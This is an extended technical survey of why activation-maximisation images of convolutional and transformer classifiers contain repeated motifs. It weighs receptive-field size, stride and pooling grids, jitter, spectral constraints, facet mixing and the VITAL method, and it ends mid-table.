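The explanation is better defended by looking at the receptive fields of the earlier features. Each conv5 unit reads a 3 × 3 block of conv4 positions, and the outermost positions in a row are 32 pixels apart. According to the occlusion measurements, each position depends on a region about 60 pixels wide. These regions overlap so much that all the positions respond to roughly the same patch, which leaves little room for separate objects.

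An fc6 unit takes input from pool5 positions that are up to 160 pixels apart along a row. Each position depends on a span of about 70 pixels, so the positions at the two ends respond to separate parts of the image. One can respond to a lighthouse on the left while the other responds to a lighthouse on the right. If both inputs raise the class output, drawing two lighthouses can raise it more than drawing one. This would explain why fully connected units show more objects than convolutional units, even though their receptive fields are larger.

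But the argument now also assumes that the later layers' weights don't penalise extra copies. An fc6 unit has a separate weight for every position, so it could combine a positive weight for a lighthouse on the left with a negative weight for one on the right. With enough such units, the network could lower the class score when there are two lighthouses. The receptive fields of the earlier features allow independent copies to form, but training determines whether the later layers penalise them. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion experiments suggest that they often don't, at least in VGG-VD-16, where a late layer responded almost identically to a photograph and a scramble of its parts.

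ResNet50 is harder to explain this way. Kim, Choi and colleagues measured effective fields in nine trained networks of the ResNet family in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). They took the central position of the last 7 × 7 grid, averaged its response over all channels and computed the gradient for many photographs of birds. They discarded negative values, averaged the results and fitted a Gaussian. The Gaussian's standard deviation ranged from about 57 to 97 pixels across the networks, while the full fields ranged from 427 to 1,451 pixels.

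For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was about 64 pixels, which is wide for a 224-pixel image. On the fitted curve, a pixel at the middle of an edge has about a fifth of the central pixel's influence, and a pixel in a corner has between 4 and 5%. By the threshold that Luo and colleagues used, nearly the whole image is in the effective field. Yet Görgün and colleagues found that two standard methods produced highly repetitive images for ResNet-50 on canvases also 224 pixels wide.

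The measurement may overstate the region that matters for a particular motif. Kim and colleagues note that the gradient for a single photograph is sparse and varies from image to image. If a channel responds to beaks, and the beak is in a different place in each photograph, the average gradient will cover a wide area even though the channel depends on a small area each time. Averaging over all channels widens it further. A single channel could therefore have a field of 70 pixels on a single image, but nobody seems to have measured this alongside the spacing of the copies.

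The data from Kim and colleagues also do not fit a simple square-root rule. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the full field more than triples, from 427 to 1,451 pixels, but the standard deviation falls slightly, to about 60. The two networks should therefore have similar distances between copies if the effective field controls the spacing, whereas ResNet-152 should have far fewer copies if the full field controls it.

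In a standard vision transformer, every image patch can draw on information from every other patch from the first layer onwards, so the architecture does not limit any later unit's receptive field to one part of the image. Görgün and colleagues still found highly repetitive class images for ViT-L-32, so repetition does not require a small receptive field built into the network.

For now, the transformer images count against receptive field size as a general explanation, though it may still limit the number of copies in convolutional networks. A trained transformer might use mostly local information even though it has access to the whole image, much as a convolutional network's effective receptive field is smaller than its full one. Showing this would require measuring this particular model, and the division into patches could also produce the regularity.

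### Starting small and enlarging

One way to reduce repetition is to start with a small canvas, which may have room for only one or two motifs, and enlarge the image later. Towards Data Science's *Feature Visualization on Convolutional Neural Networks (Keras)* describes a simple version for VGG16. The program starts from a small noisy image and maximises a channel's average response for a fixed number of steps. It then enlarges the image by 20% and repeats both steps until the image reaches the desired size. According to the tutorial, this gradual enlargement produces larger shapes, while the program otherwise tends to produce a small pattern that repeats many times.

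Enlarging the image stretches the patterns already in it, whereas adding empty canvas does not. After seven rounds, a pattern that survived otherwise unchanged would be about 3.6 times its original width. The program would then have a large-scale layout to refine instead of having to build one from noise.

When the image is enlarged, the stretched pattern apparently doesn't break up completely into small copies again, as it should if the channel's receptive field alone fixed the distance between copies. This suggests that the final spacing depends on the path the optimisation takes as well as on the network. Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, and a large pattern can be one even if many small copies would score higher.

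The tutorial is informal and reports no counts, so this is weak evidence. It also describes starting from noise, uniform grey and a gradual fade, which gave fairly similar results for any one filter. That would fit the idea that the size of the starting canvas matters more than its initial content, although the tutorial doesn't compare the two directly.

### Centre-biased regularisation

The five-phase method of Nguyen and colleagues uses the same technique for AlexNet's class outputs. The canvas grows by 20% at each enlargement, so an object 100 pixels wide in the first phase is about 144 pixels wide by the third, unless the program redraws it.

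Other settings change along with the canvas to stop new objects from appearing. After each gradient step, the program replaces the image with a smoother one, and a weight controls how close the smooth image must stay to the original. This weight rises from 0.001 to 0.08 and then 2 over the first three phases, so the smoothing starts very strong and becomes much weaker. The step size falls from 11 to 6 and then 1, so the program makes its large changes while the image is still too blurred to hold small fragments.

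Because the patches come from near the middle, the centre of the image gets more updates than the edges. Only the short fifth phase allows patches from anywhere on the canvas, to even out the sharpness between the centre and the edges.

The method's final canvas is larger than the usual one and has fewer copies, which is compatible with the canvas explanation if canvas size means the area that the program can freely redraw rather than the whole picture. Most of the drawing happens in a restricted area. The 127-pixel region that the program sharpens in the fourth phase is less than twice as wide as the 70 pixels that affect a typical pool5 unit, which leaves little room for separate copies.

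Smoothing alone could have much the same effect, though, since a heavily blurred image can't contain small separate motifs, however large the canvas is.

Nguyen and colleagues also combined the centre bias with starting images made by averaging 15 similar training photographs, but the results were not substantially better than with the averaged images alone. They suggest that the averages already supplied a layout, which in ImageNet is usually one centred object. If so, centre bias, gradual enlargement and averaged photographs all help in a similar way, by giving the image a large-scale layout before the program starts adding fine detail.

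## How strides and pooling leave a regular grid

A summed objective on a large canvas can account for many copies of a motif, but it doesn't explain why they might line up. Strides and pooling could explain this, because they pass an uneven gradient back to the image. There is good evidence that this gradient produces fine checkerboards, but much weaker evidence that it also produces rows of eyes or lighthouses.

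### Counting how often each pixel is covered

Take a single row of pixels. A filter with weights $w_0, \dots, w_{k-1}$ and stride $s$ computes the outputs

$$y_j = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_i\, x_{sj+i}.$$

Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the objective with respect to $y_j$. A pixel affects every output whose window contains it, so the gradient at pixel $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_m} = \sum_j w_{m-sj}\, g_j,$$

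where the sum runs over the windows that contain the pixel. In the backward pass, each $g_j$ therefore adds a scaled copy of the filter to the gradient image, and neighbouring copies start $s$ pixels apart. This operation is a transposed convolution, also known as deconvolution. Networks that generate images use it to turn a small grid of values into a larger one.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the copies overlap unevenly when the kernel size is not divisible by the stride. With a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, the windows cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on, so even-numbered pixels lie in two windows and odd-numbered pixels in one. In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so a pixel can lie in one, two or four windows. AlexNet's pooling windows also have a size of 3 and a stride of 2.

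In AlexNet's first layer (kernel size 11, stride 4), the number of kernel positions covering each pixel repeats as 3, 3, 3, 2 along each axis, so in two dimensions it ranges from 4 to 9.

### Grids from several layers

A second layer with stride 2 has the same uneven coverage, but its inputs are already 2 pixels apart, so its pattern repeats every 4 pixels of the image. A third such layer adds a period of 8 pixels. One can count the routes from each pixel to the top layer in the same way as for the effective receptive field:

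| Layers | Routes per pixel along a line | Largest to smallest in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel 4, stride 2 | 2, 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Kernel 11, stride 4 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Kernel 3, stride 2 | 2, 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Two layers of kernel 3, stride 2 | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Three layers of kernel 3, stride 2 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 25 to 1 |

The counts treat all weights as equal and assume a uniform gradient at the top. A channel objective gives a roughly uniform gradient away from the borders. With a single-position objective, the top layer's stride has no effect because the objective uses only one of that layer's windows, but the strides below it still leave a grid.

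AlexNet's strides of 4, 2, 2 and 2 can produce patterns with periods of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. According to Odena and colleagues, stacked layers can in principle cancel each other's patterns but often compound them. A layer with stride 1 dampens the patterns, and can remove a pattern completely if the pattern's period divides the layer's kernel size. AlexNet has no stride-1 layer between its first strided filter and the pixels, so nothing smooths the 4-pixel pattern.

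### How learned weights create or cancel a grid

Pixels that are covered equally often can still receive different gradients. A filter with four weights and a stride of 2 covers every pixel twice, but if the weights are 1, 1, 3 and 1, a uniform gradient at the output gives the even-numbered pixels 1 + 3 = 4 and the odd-numbered pixels 1 + 1 = 2. Conversely, a filter with weights 1, 2 and 1 and a stride of 2 covers the pixels unevenly but gives each one a total of 2.

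*Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, by Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, extended the general condition for avoiding the grid from signal processing to convolutional networks. Taking every $s$-th weight divides a filter's weights into $s$ groups. If the groups have different sums, a uniform gradient becomes a pattern with a period of $s$ pixels. Ruling out the grid in this way requires equal group sums in every filter in the layer, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. In networks that generate images, Odena and colleagues found that even layers with equal coverage often learned weights that caused similar, though milder, artefacts.

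Sugawara and colleagues built the condition into a ResNet-32, a small image classifier, by averaging over neighbouring pixels at each strided layer. Their example gradient from the ordinary network had a checkerboard, but those from two modified versions did not. The better version had an error rate of 9.35% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel photographs, compared with 10.05% for the ordinary network, so the grid is evidently not necessary for good classification.

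The same problem can be described in terms of frequencies. Going backwards through a stride of 2 is equivalent to inserting a zero after every gradient value and then applying the filter at every pixel. A constant gradient of 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant ½ plus a wave that alternates between ½ and −½. The grid disappears only if the filter removes this wave. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*, show that inserting zeros always adds high-frequency replicas of a signal's spectrum. This is a form of aliasing, in which a change in sampling makes one frequency appear as another. The replicas copy the signal's frequency content and don't add a second eye next to the first in the image.

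In some image-restoration networks, grids were often invisible until an adversarial attack, which uses gradients to make small harmful changes to the input, brought them out. The parallel with activation maximisation is loose because those grids came from the forward pass, but it makes it plausible that repeated gradient steps can amplify a grid too faint to see at first.

### Demonstrations in generated images and DeepDream

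Odena and colleagues tested the explanation on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Generators with transposed convolutions in their last two layers produced artefacts with periods of 2 and 4 pixels. When only the last layer was a transposed convolution, only the 2-pixel pattern remained. The artefacts disappeared when every layer used resize-convolution, which enlarges the grid by repeating its values and then applies an ordinary convolution with stride 1.

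The same differences appeared before training, when the weights were still random, so neither the training images nor the training procedure can have caused those grids. Resize-convolution also removed heavy checkerboard patterns from networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting.

Another of their experiments is closer to activation maximisation because the grid comes from a gradient. They took a generator with no built-in tendency for or against checkerboards and changed only the discriminator, whose gradient trains the generator. A discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer led to strong 2-pixel artefacts, while one with an ordinary first convolution led to very mild ones.

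They also ran DeepDream with the image always at the same position relative to the network, which produced severe artefacts. Changing the position at each step reduced them. These are example images without measurements, but the generator, discriminator and DeepDream results all fit the arithmetic.

### What max pooling adds

In the backward pass, max pooling sends each window's whole gradient to the position that held the largest value. In a 2 × 2 window, the other three positions get nothing. Average pooling gives all four an equal share.

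In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's decision. They measured how much of each gradient's strength lay at high frequencies in ResNet50, and found that this share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling weakened the high frequencies. VGG16 showed a similar pattern.

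Researchers disagree on whether to call the pattern from max pooling a checkerboard. Muzellec and colleagues do, but Odena and colleagues describe it as a separate, less organised pattern, and Sugawara and colleagues also treat the two artefacts as different. Overlap between pooling windows may explain part of the disagreement. When windows don't overlap, the largest value can be anywhere in each window, so the gradient is patchy but no position always gets more. AlexNet's windows do overlap, and a position that lies in four of them can hold the largest value in all four. For random values, that position would receive on average four times the gradient of a position in a single window, so the gradient would again form a fixed grid.

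Much of this fine structure seems to carry little information. When Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from a gradient, the gradient predicted the effect of a small change to the image almost as well as before.

Some high-frequency noise might remain even without strides or pooling. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features in general, while perturbing the input dampens them. That result is too general to explain a period of exactly 2 or 4 pixels, which the stride arithmetic does explain.

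### Patches, tiles, borders and wrap-around

The patches of a standard vision transformer don't overlap, so its first step is equivalent to a convolution whose kernel size equals its stride. Every pixel has a coverage of 1, but pixels at the same position in each patch go through the same weights, so the gradient can still repeat from patch to patch. By the condition on group sums, a patch filter avoids a grid only if all its weights are equal.

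Later layers keep this division into patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the network stores a separate array of feature values for each patch, and maps a feature's response patch by patch. ViT-L-32 divides a 224-pixel image into 7 × 7 patches. If the objective sums one feature's response over all of them, it can reward up to 49 responses spaced 32 pixels apart, and both the patch grid and the sum would then contribute to the repetition.

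Fine noise can be worse in transformers than in older networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the spectra of class images that a standard Fourier method had produced for a vision transformer, and found far more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG, even though VGG uses max pooling and a standard vision transformer doesn't. The effects of uneven gradients from pooling therefore don't always persist in the finished image.

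If a canvas is too large for the computer's memory, the program can compute the gradient in separate tiles. Near the edge of a tile, the network receives padding instead of the neighbouring part of the picture. This can leave straight seams at the tile spacing, often hundreds of pixels apart. Shifting the canvas randomly before dividing it into tiles moves the seams at each step.

Convolutional layers usually pad their input with zeros, and the effects can reach well inside the image. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed this by feeding networks random or constant images. A constant image has no motifs, so any lines or grids in the responses must come from the network. They also found that ResNet-50 uses padding unevenly on a 224-pixel input, because each downsampling layer skips the padding on the right and bottom. This made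 some of the learned filters lopsided, and the asymmetry disappeared in a network trained on 225-pixel images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues added 16 pixels of padding around the synthesised image to guard against edge artefacts, then cropped them off.

In the same work on debugging, Alsallakh and colleagues gave a street-scene network a blank image containing a single object. One layer responded in nine evenly spaced places, which looks more like a repeated motif. The spacing matched the layer's dilation, the gap between the points that a filter reads. If a program maximised one position of such a layer, the gradient would go to nine separate places. The program might draw something similar in each, and the dilation could then directly set the distance between copies. However, most of the images in this literature come from standard classifiers, which don't use dilated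 filters.

A Fourier parameterisation builds the image from waves that complete a whole number of cycles across the canvas, so the image wraps around, with the right edge continuing at the left and the bottom at the top. Favouring low frequencies also spreads each change over nearby pixels, including those across the edge. A motif cut off on one side may continue on the other, and a viewer could count it twice. This doesn't explain several complete copies in the middle.

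### Jitter removes grids but not ostrich heads

Jitter weakens grids because it moves them relative to the canvas. With a coverage of 2, 1, 2, 1, a pixel that counts twice at one step counts once after a shift of one pixel, so all pixels average 1.5. To even out a coarser grid, the shifts must span its whole period. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by a second shift of up to 8. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) found the same benefit outside photographs, where jitter together with slight rotations greatly reduced high-frequency noise.

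Some methods cannot use large shifts (jitter) for every layer. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) maximised a channel's response at its central position, and strong jitter made a high response there less reliable. The paper therefore used no jitter for the earliest blocks it studied, 4 pixels for some later blocks and 16 for the rest. Without jitter, a fine grid can stay in one place throughout the optimisation.

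Experiments on AlexNet by Nguyen and colleagues provide a good test of whether the grid causes the repeats. A 227-pixel crop can take 46 positions in each direction on their 272-pixel canvas, while the network's coarsest grid has a period of 32 pixels. Random crops therefore reach every alignment with that grid, although 14 of the 32 come up twice as often as the others. This should even out most of the difference between strong and weak pixels, yet the repeated fragments remained. Nguyen and colleagues also found that images made with total variation alone were as good as those made with both total variation and jitter, though they judged this by eye and didn't measure spacing. If the grid were the main cause of the repeats, jitter should have made a clear difference.

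A grid also does not determine what the motif looks like. Untrained networks have grids too, and the coverage is the same whether the program maximises a fox or a lighthouse. A stronger gradient at one place could let an ear develop sooner there, but the ear's shape has to come from the trained weights.

Without jitter, the grid might still influence where copies settle. If it does, the distances between copies should cluster around multiples of the total stride, and shifting the canvas by part of a stride should move the copies. Regular spacing alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because under the theorem by Saxe and colleagues, regular stripes arise even with a filter that moves one pixel at a time.

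### Repetition with a fixed spectrum

MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues introduced, makes a strict lattice of copies impossible, at least on paper. It fixes the magnitude (strength) of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs, and the program changes only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\, e^{i\varphi}\right),$$

where $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels.

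The argument against a lattice is an inference from this formula that Fel and colleagues don't make themselves. Suppose a 512-pixel canvas repeats exactly every 64 pixels in both directions. Its spectrum is then zero except at one frequency in 64. The average spectrum of photographs spreads over all frequencies, so no choice of phases can produce that image. If the magnitudes fall in inverse proportion to frequency, as they roughly do in photographs, only about 1% of the image's variance can lie at the lattice frequencies.

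Fixing the magnitudes also fixes how well the whole image matches a shifted version of itself. Identical eyes 64 pixels apart would improve the match at a shift of 64 pixels, so something else in the image would have to cancel the improvement. But eyes that vary in size, angle and spacing match each other poorly pixel by pixel, so MACO can draw many of them without violating the constraint.

This would explain why Görgün and colleagues still found MACO's images highly repetitive. Fel and colleagues themselves note that synthesised images often contain repeated patterns, and they use a transparency mask to hide the less important areas. The mask changes the spectrum, so the constraint holds only for the image before masking.

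The rest of the method weakens the constraint further and may even encourage repetition. At each step, the network receives a random crop that averages 25% of the image, enlarged to the input size with added noise. The fixed spectrum applies to the whole canvas, so a single crop can be much more regular. Crops from opposite corners can also share no pixels, which favours several copies of the motif, as random crops of a very large canvas would for AlexNet.

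Fel and colleagues tested what happens without the crops, using FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts several patch sizes. Removing the crops raised the average logit from 5.05 to 8.18, but the images were further from real photographs on both of their measures. They didn't report the number of copies, so it isn't clear how much of the repetition comes from the crops. A stride grid is a less likely cause, because the crops change position and scale at every step, so no grid stays aligned with the canvas for long.

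## Repetition that comes from the training images

Strides, canvas size and a summed objective could produce repeats whatever photographs a network was trained on. The remaining explanation, sometimes called multimodality, attributes the repeats to the photographs. In statistics, a multimodal distribution is one with several peaks, or modes. Here the word is used for two different claims, which predict different images.

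### Two meanings of multimodality

One proposed explanation is that the training photographs a unit learned from already contain many copies of the motif. For example, shops display fruit in rows, and a remote control has dozens of similar buttons. If most photographs of a class look like this, a synthesised image with many copies accurately shows what the unit learned, which can be called "faithful repetition".

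The other claim is that the unit responds to several facets, such as red peppers, green peppers and peppers cut in half. This explanation doesn't require any photograph to contain repeats. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that, because the objective doesn't specify which facet to draw, different areas of the canvas may develop fragments of different facets, which is called facet mixing.

It is easy to check whether a motif repeats because it does so in the training photographs, since one can look at them. This explanation works for some classes, such as "pineapple". Görgün and colleagues found that the three channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer that mattered most for that class detect groups of fruit, which many of the training photographs show. The explanation fails for "beacon", because the typical photograph has one lighthouse.

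Facet mixing should produce varied fragments rather than near-identical copies. If a canvas has nine fragments and each independently shows one of the unit's ten equally likely facets, about six different facets will appear on average, and the chance that all nine fragments show the same one is 1 in 100 million. Even if one facet has an 80% chance of appearing in each fragment, the chance that it appears in all nine is only 13%. Matching copies become likely only when one facet dominates so completely that there is hardly any mixing.

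However, facets can share parts. An ostrich's head looks much the same in a close-up and in a distant view, apart from its size. Mixing these two facets would give similar heads at different scales, which is roughly what many class images show. But facet mixing doesn't explain why the program fills nine places instead of one. The objective still has to reward fragments in several places at once for that to happen.

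### Variety in position

Photographs of a class also differ in where the object appears. This can favour near-identical copies even if every photograph contains only one.

The best illustration comes from Wei and colleagues, who optimised class images for an AlexNet-type network. They switched on only some positions of its last pooling layer, so that the class output depended on one part of the picture at a time. For "terrier", every part produced much the same dog's head, while for "monastery" the top produced domes, the middle windows and the bottom doors.

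A terrier's head can be almost anywhere in a photograph, whereas domes are usually above doors. When all the positions are switched on, the terrier image should therefore have similar heads all over it, while the monastery image should have different parts in roughly the right places. On this account, the training photographs influence whether a motif repeats as well as what it looks like. But no photograph needs to have shown two heads, so the copies also depend on a class output that adds up evidence from different positions. The paper illustrates the point with just these two classes, so it isn't clear how many others behave like the terrier.

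### Multifaceted feature visualisation

Nguyen and colleagues tested their hypothesis by starting the optimisation from a single facet instead of from noise. For a class with about 1,300 training photographs, the method works as follows:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the 4,096 responses of fc7, the last hidden layer.
2. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most.
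3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts photographs with similar responses close together.
4. Divide the map into 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest each centre, and run ordinary activation maximisation from that blurry average.

The researchers also tried averages of 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and found that 15 worked best. They set the number of clusters by hand, so getting ten images for a class doesn't mean its unit has ten facets.

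The resulting images differed in colour, viewpoint and number of objects. The bell-pepper images included one red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. Other images showed convertibles from the front and from behind, the inside and outside of cinemas, and bow ties on people and on cats.

In some of these facets, the repetition accurately reflects the training images. One kind of "grocery store" photograph shows rows of produce, and so does the image synthesised for that cluster. The network was sometimes more confident that such an image showed custard apples or figs than a grocery store. A method that favours a single centred object, such as centre-biased regularisation, would misrepresent these facets.

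Hidden units have facets as well. To look for them, the researchers clustered the 1,000 validation photographs, or patches of them, that activated each unit most. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two convolutional layers. From conv3 onwards, the images for one unit differed, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of object. Facet mixing therefore can't explain much of the repetition in images for the earliest layers.

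Starting from one facet reduced the repeated fragments in class images but didn't remove them. This fits the facet hypothesis, but the layout supplied by the averaged photographs could also explain it. Nguyen and colleagues also considered whether each average preserves translucent versions of its 15 originals, and the program recovers one or more of them. However, the program often didn't follow the outlines in an average, and it drew a cheeseburger and a milk can smaller than the averages suggested. The researchers didn't regard this evidence as conclusive. They also compared their method with older ones by eye, using only the image from each class's largest cluster.

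### Starting from a blend of two facets

In a further experiment, the optimisation started from each of eight blends of two photographs, which showed the same class but came from different clusters. The blends ranged from mostly one photograph to mostly the other. The program usually settled on one of the two facets instead of drawing a hybrid.

There were exceptions. In a series for "fishing reel", most starts led to a fisherman against water and sky or a fish on grass, but the first two gave a close-up of a reel, a different and more common facet. Blends of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open pepper led to a whole pepper with inconsistent colours. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers may be so common in the training set that many starts lead to them, or that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers.

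The experiment leaves out the condition under which facet mixing should be strongest, so the usual result is weaker evidence against mixing than it seems. A program that tends to draw different facets in different places might be expected to do so when the starting image is a blend of two facets. But a blend contains both in the same proportions everywhere, so it biases the whole canvas the same way. Random noise varies from place to place, so one corner may happen to resemble a red pepper and another a green one.

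The extra ostriches described earlier came from the two ends of one such series, where the program started from a single, unblended photograph. At each end, it kept to that photograph's facet, either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a plain, so a motif can repeat even when the image doesn't mix facets.

### Units that give the same hybrid from every start

For some units in AlexNet's hidden fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, the starting image barely affected the result. One fc6 unit responded strongly to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The program produced nearly the same picture, something like a turtle wearing goggles, whichever group's average image it started from. Another unit gave a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Some fc7 units also gave one picture from every starting image, but that picture was more coherent,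 such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

The unit may really detect a mixture, or an abstract category such as "something underwater". It may respond to a round outline that many of the photographs share, or it may be one small part of a code spread across many units, with no meaning by itself. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods that mark the pixels responsible for a response, but neither showed which explanation is correct.

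The facets of these units are therefore still unknown. If ten different starts lead to a single outcome, the unit could have one facet, which the hybrid depicts accurately. It could also have several facets, with the optimisation reaching the same image from nearly any start. Class outputs are easier to interpret because we know from the label what they should detect. The "ostrich" output still produced ostriches when the program started from averages of other birds, or of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but this doesn't show that ostriches have only one appearance.

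Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, demonstrated the problem on a unit whose facets they knew. They modelled a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle whatever their phase, meaning wherever the stripes begin. Their model gave at least 80% of its maximum response at every phase. Yet four of six ordinary optimisation runs ended at the same image, which made the cell look selective for a single phase.

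### Separating facets by masking or by a diversity term

In 2015, Wei and colleagues had already tried to separate the facets of a class. They also clustered training photographs by their fc7 responses, and called the clusters styles. They then changed the network rather than the starting image, letting only the fc7 units that were active for the chosen style pass on a signal during optimisation. The styles differed in scale, angle, colour, state and content. When the researchers instead switched off random halves of fc6 and fc7, the choice of units affected the style more than the starting noise did.

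This controls facets more directly than an averaged photograph does, because it adds no layout to the image. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that the 2015 work showed only two facets per class.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors optimise several images at once and reward them for being different, with no clustering at all. For each image, they compute the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions:

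$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\, a_j(x,y),$$

where $a_i(x,y)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The diversity term for a set of images is

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two images in the set, and "vec" writes a matrix as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. The program maximises $C$ together with the usual objective, which makes the images less alike. One GoogLeNet unit turned out to respond to several kinds of ball, and another to cats, foxes and cars.

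Suppose one image contains a motif once, another contains it nine times without overlap, and the channels respond to nothing else. The second Gram matrix is nine times the first, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 and the term can't favour one copy over nine. The term may reduce facet mixing by letting each image specialise, but it doesn't require any single image to be coherent.

The diversity term can also create new motifs. Olah and his co-authors warn that pushing the images to differ can cause unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, to appear. An extra eye in such a set may therefore come from the diversity term rather than the unit. The term can also separate images in unnatural ways, for example by failing to keep footballs apart from golf or tennis balls.

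Cadena and colleagues used a related method but rewarded only the smallest distance between any two images. In their complex-cell model, maximising the average distance would allow half the images to be identical, as long as the two halves were far apart. Maximising the smallest distance instead spread six images evenly over all the phases.

### Units that detect a repeated texture

The same method revealed units that detect repeating patterns. Cadena and colleagues applied it to the early and middle layers of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. They maximised the response at one position at a time, on a canvas exactly the size of its receptive field, and kept each unit's average response above 90% of its maximum. One unit in the layer conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the lines' position or angle. The repeated lines can't be explained by adding up responses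 across positions or by spare room on the canvas, because this setup had neither.

This variety was learned. Within the 90% limit, the smallest distance between two images for a conv3_1 unit could grow by a factor of 2 to 100, while units in a network with random weights allowed much less variety. The regular patterns themselves may not require training, since the theorem by Saxe and colleagues gives stripes for random filters too. Architecture also matters, as ResNet-50 learned from the same photographs but had far fewer units of this kind in its early layers.

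Other VGG-19 units detected a shape in a particular place. One responded to a circular pattern in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left. Maximising its average response over all windows of a larger canvas, which is similar to a channel objective, filled the canvas with oriented edges, and the circle disappeared. A repetitive channel image is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects anything repetitive.

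*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* suggests that repetitive tiling in the middle and deep layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier, may contribute to the network's tolerance of changes in pose and scale. The tiling could be a learned feature with that function. But an image that maximises a whole channel tends to look the same after a shift, whatever the channel detects, so the tiled images don't show that the network relies on tiling.

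### Matching the responses to real photographs

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues use training photographs as references instead of maximising a response. For a class, they choose 50 photographs at random and look for an image that produces a similar distribution of responses in each channel. For a hidden unit, the references are the image patches that activate it most.

Let a channel have $D$ positions. Sort its responses to the synthesised image from smallest to largest, and write $z_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th value. Do the same for each reference photograph, and write $\bar r_{(i)}$ for the average of the $i$-th values. The sort-matching loss for the channel is

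$$L = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(z_{(i)} - \bar r_{(i)}\right)^2.$$

The program averages this over the channels of a layer, adds the results for several layers, and minimises the total plus small penalties on total variation and pixel values. Each step moves the strongest response among the positions towards the strongest reference value, the second strongest towards the second strongest, and so on.

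A made-up example shows why this discourages copies. Suppose a beak channel has 49 positions, and a typical photograph produces a response of 10 at two of them and zero elsewhere. An image with one beak produces the same responses, so its loss is zero. An image with four beaks has eight strong responses, six too many, so its loss is 6 × 100/49, or about 12. A channel objective would score the four beaks higher, because the sum rises from 20 to 80. If the reference photographs also contained four beaks, VITAL would penalise the image with one beak instead, so it allows repetition that matches the photographs.

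The loss limits the number of strong responses but not where they occur, because sorting discards their positions. Görgün and colleagues accordingly report that the method struggles with complex spatial arrangements and produces unrealistic structure in some images, such as one of a Persian cat. Averaging the sorted values can also mix facets. If half the photographs show one pineapple and half show nine, the average matches neither. In another experiment, the researchers divided each of three classes into 10 clusters and made one image from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster centre. The images covered different parts of each class, much as the clusters of Nguyen and colleagues did.

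For a hidden unit, VITAL also multiplies each response by an estimate of its relevance to that unit before comparing the distributions. It does this because a channel that detects grass, for example, may be active in most photographs of birds even though it doesn't affect a unit that detects beaks.

Realistic local detail alone doesn't prevent repetition. Wei and colleagues (2015) penalised image patches that differed from the nearest patches in real photographs, but Nguyen and colleagues still saw duplicated pieces of lighthouse in the resulting "beacon" image. Every piece of a second lighthouse can match a real patch, but a count of strong responses over the whole canvas can still reveal the duplication.

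### How the images scored

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with a standard Fourier method and with MACO, the fixed-spectrum method, on five networks. They classified each image with the original network and with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top choice was the intended class.

| Network | Own network: Fourier | Own network: MACO | Own network: VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: real photographs |
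|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
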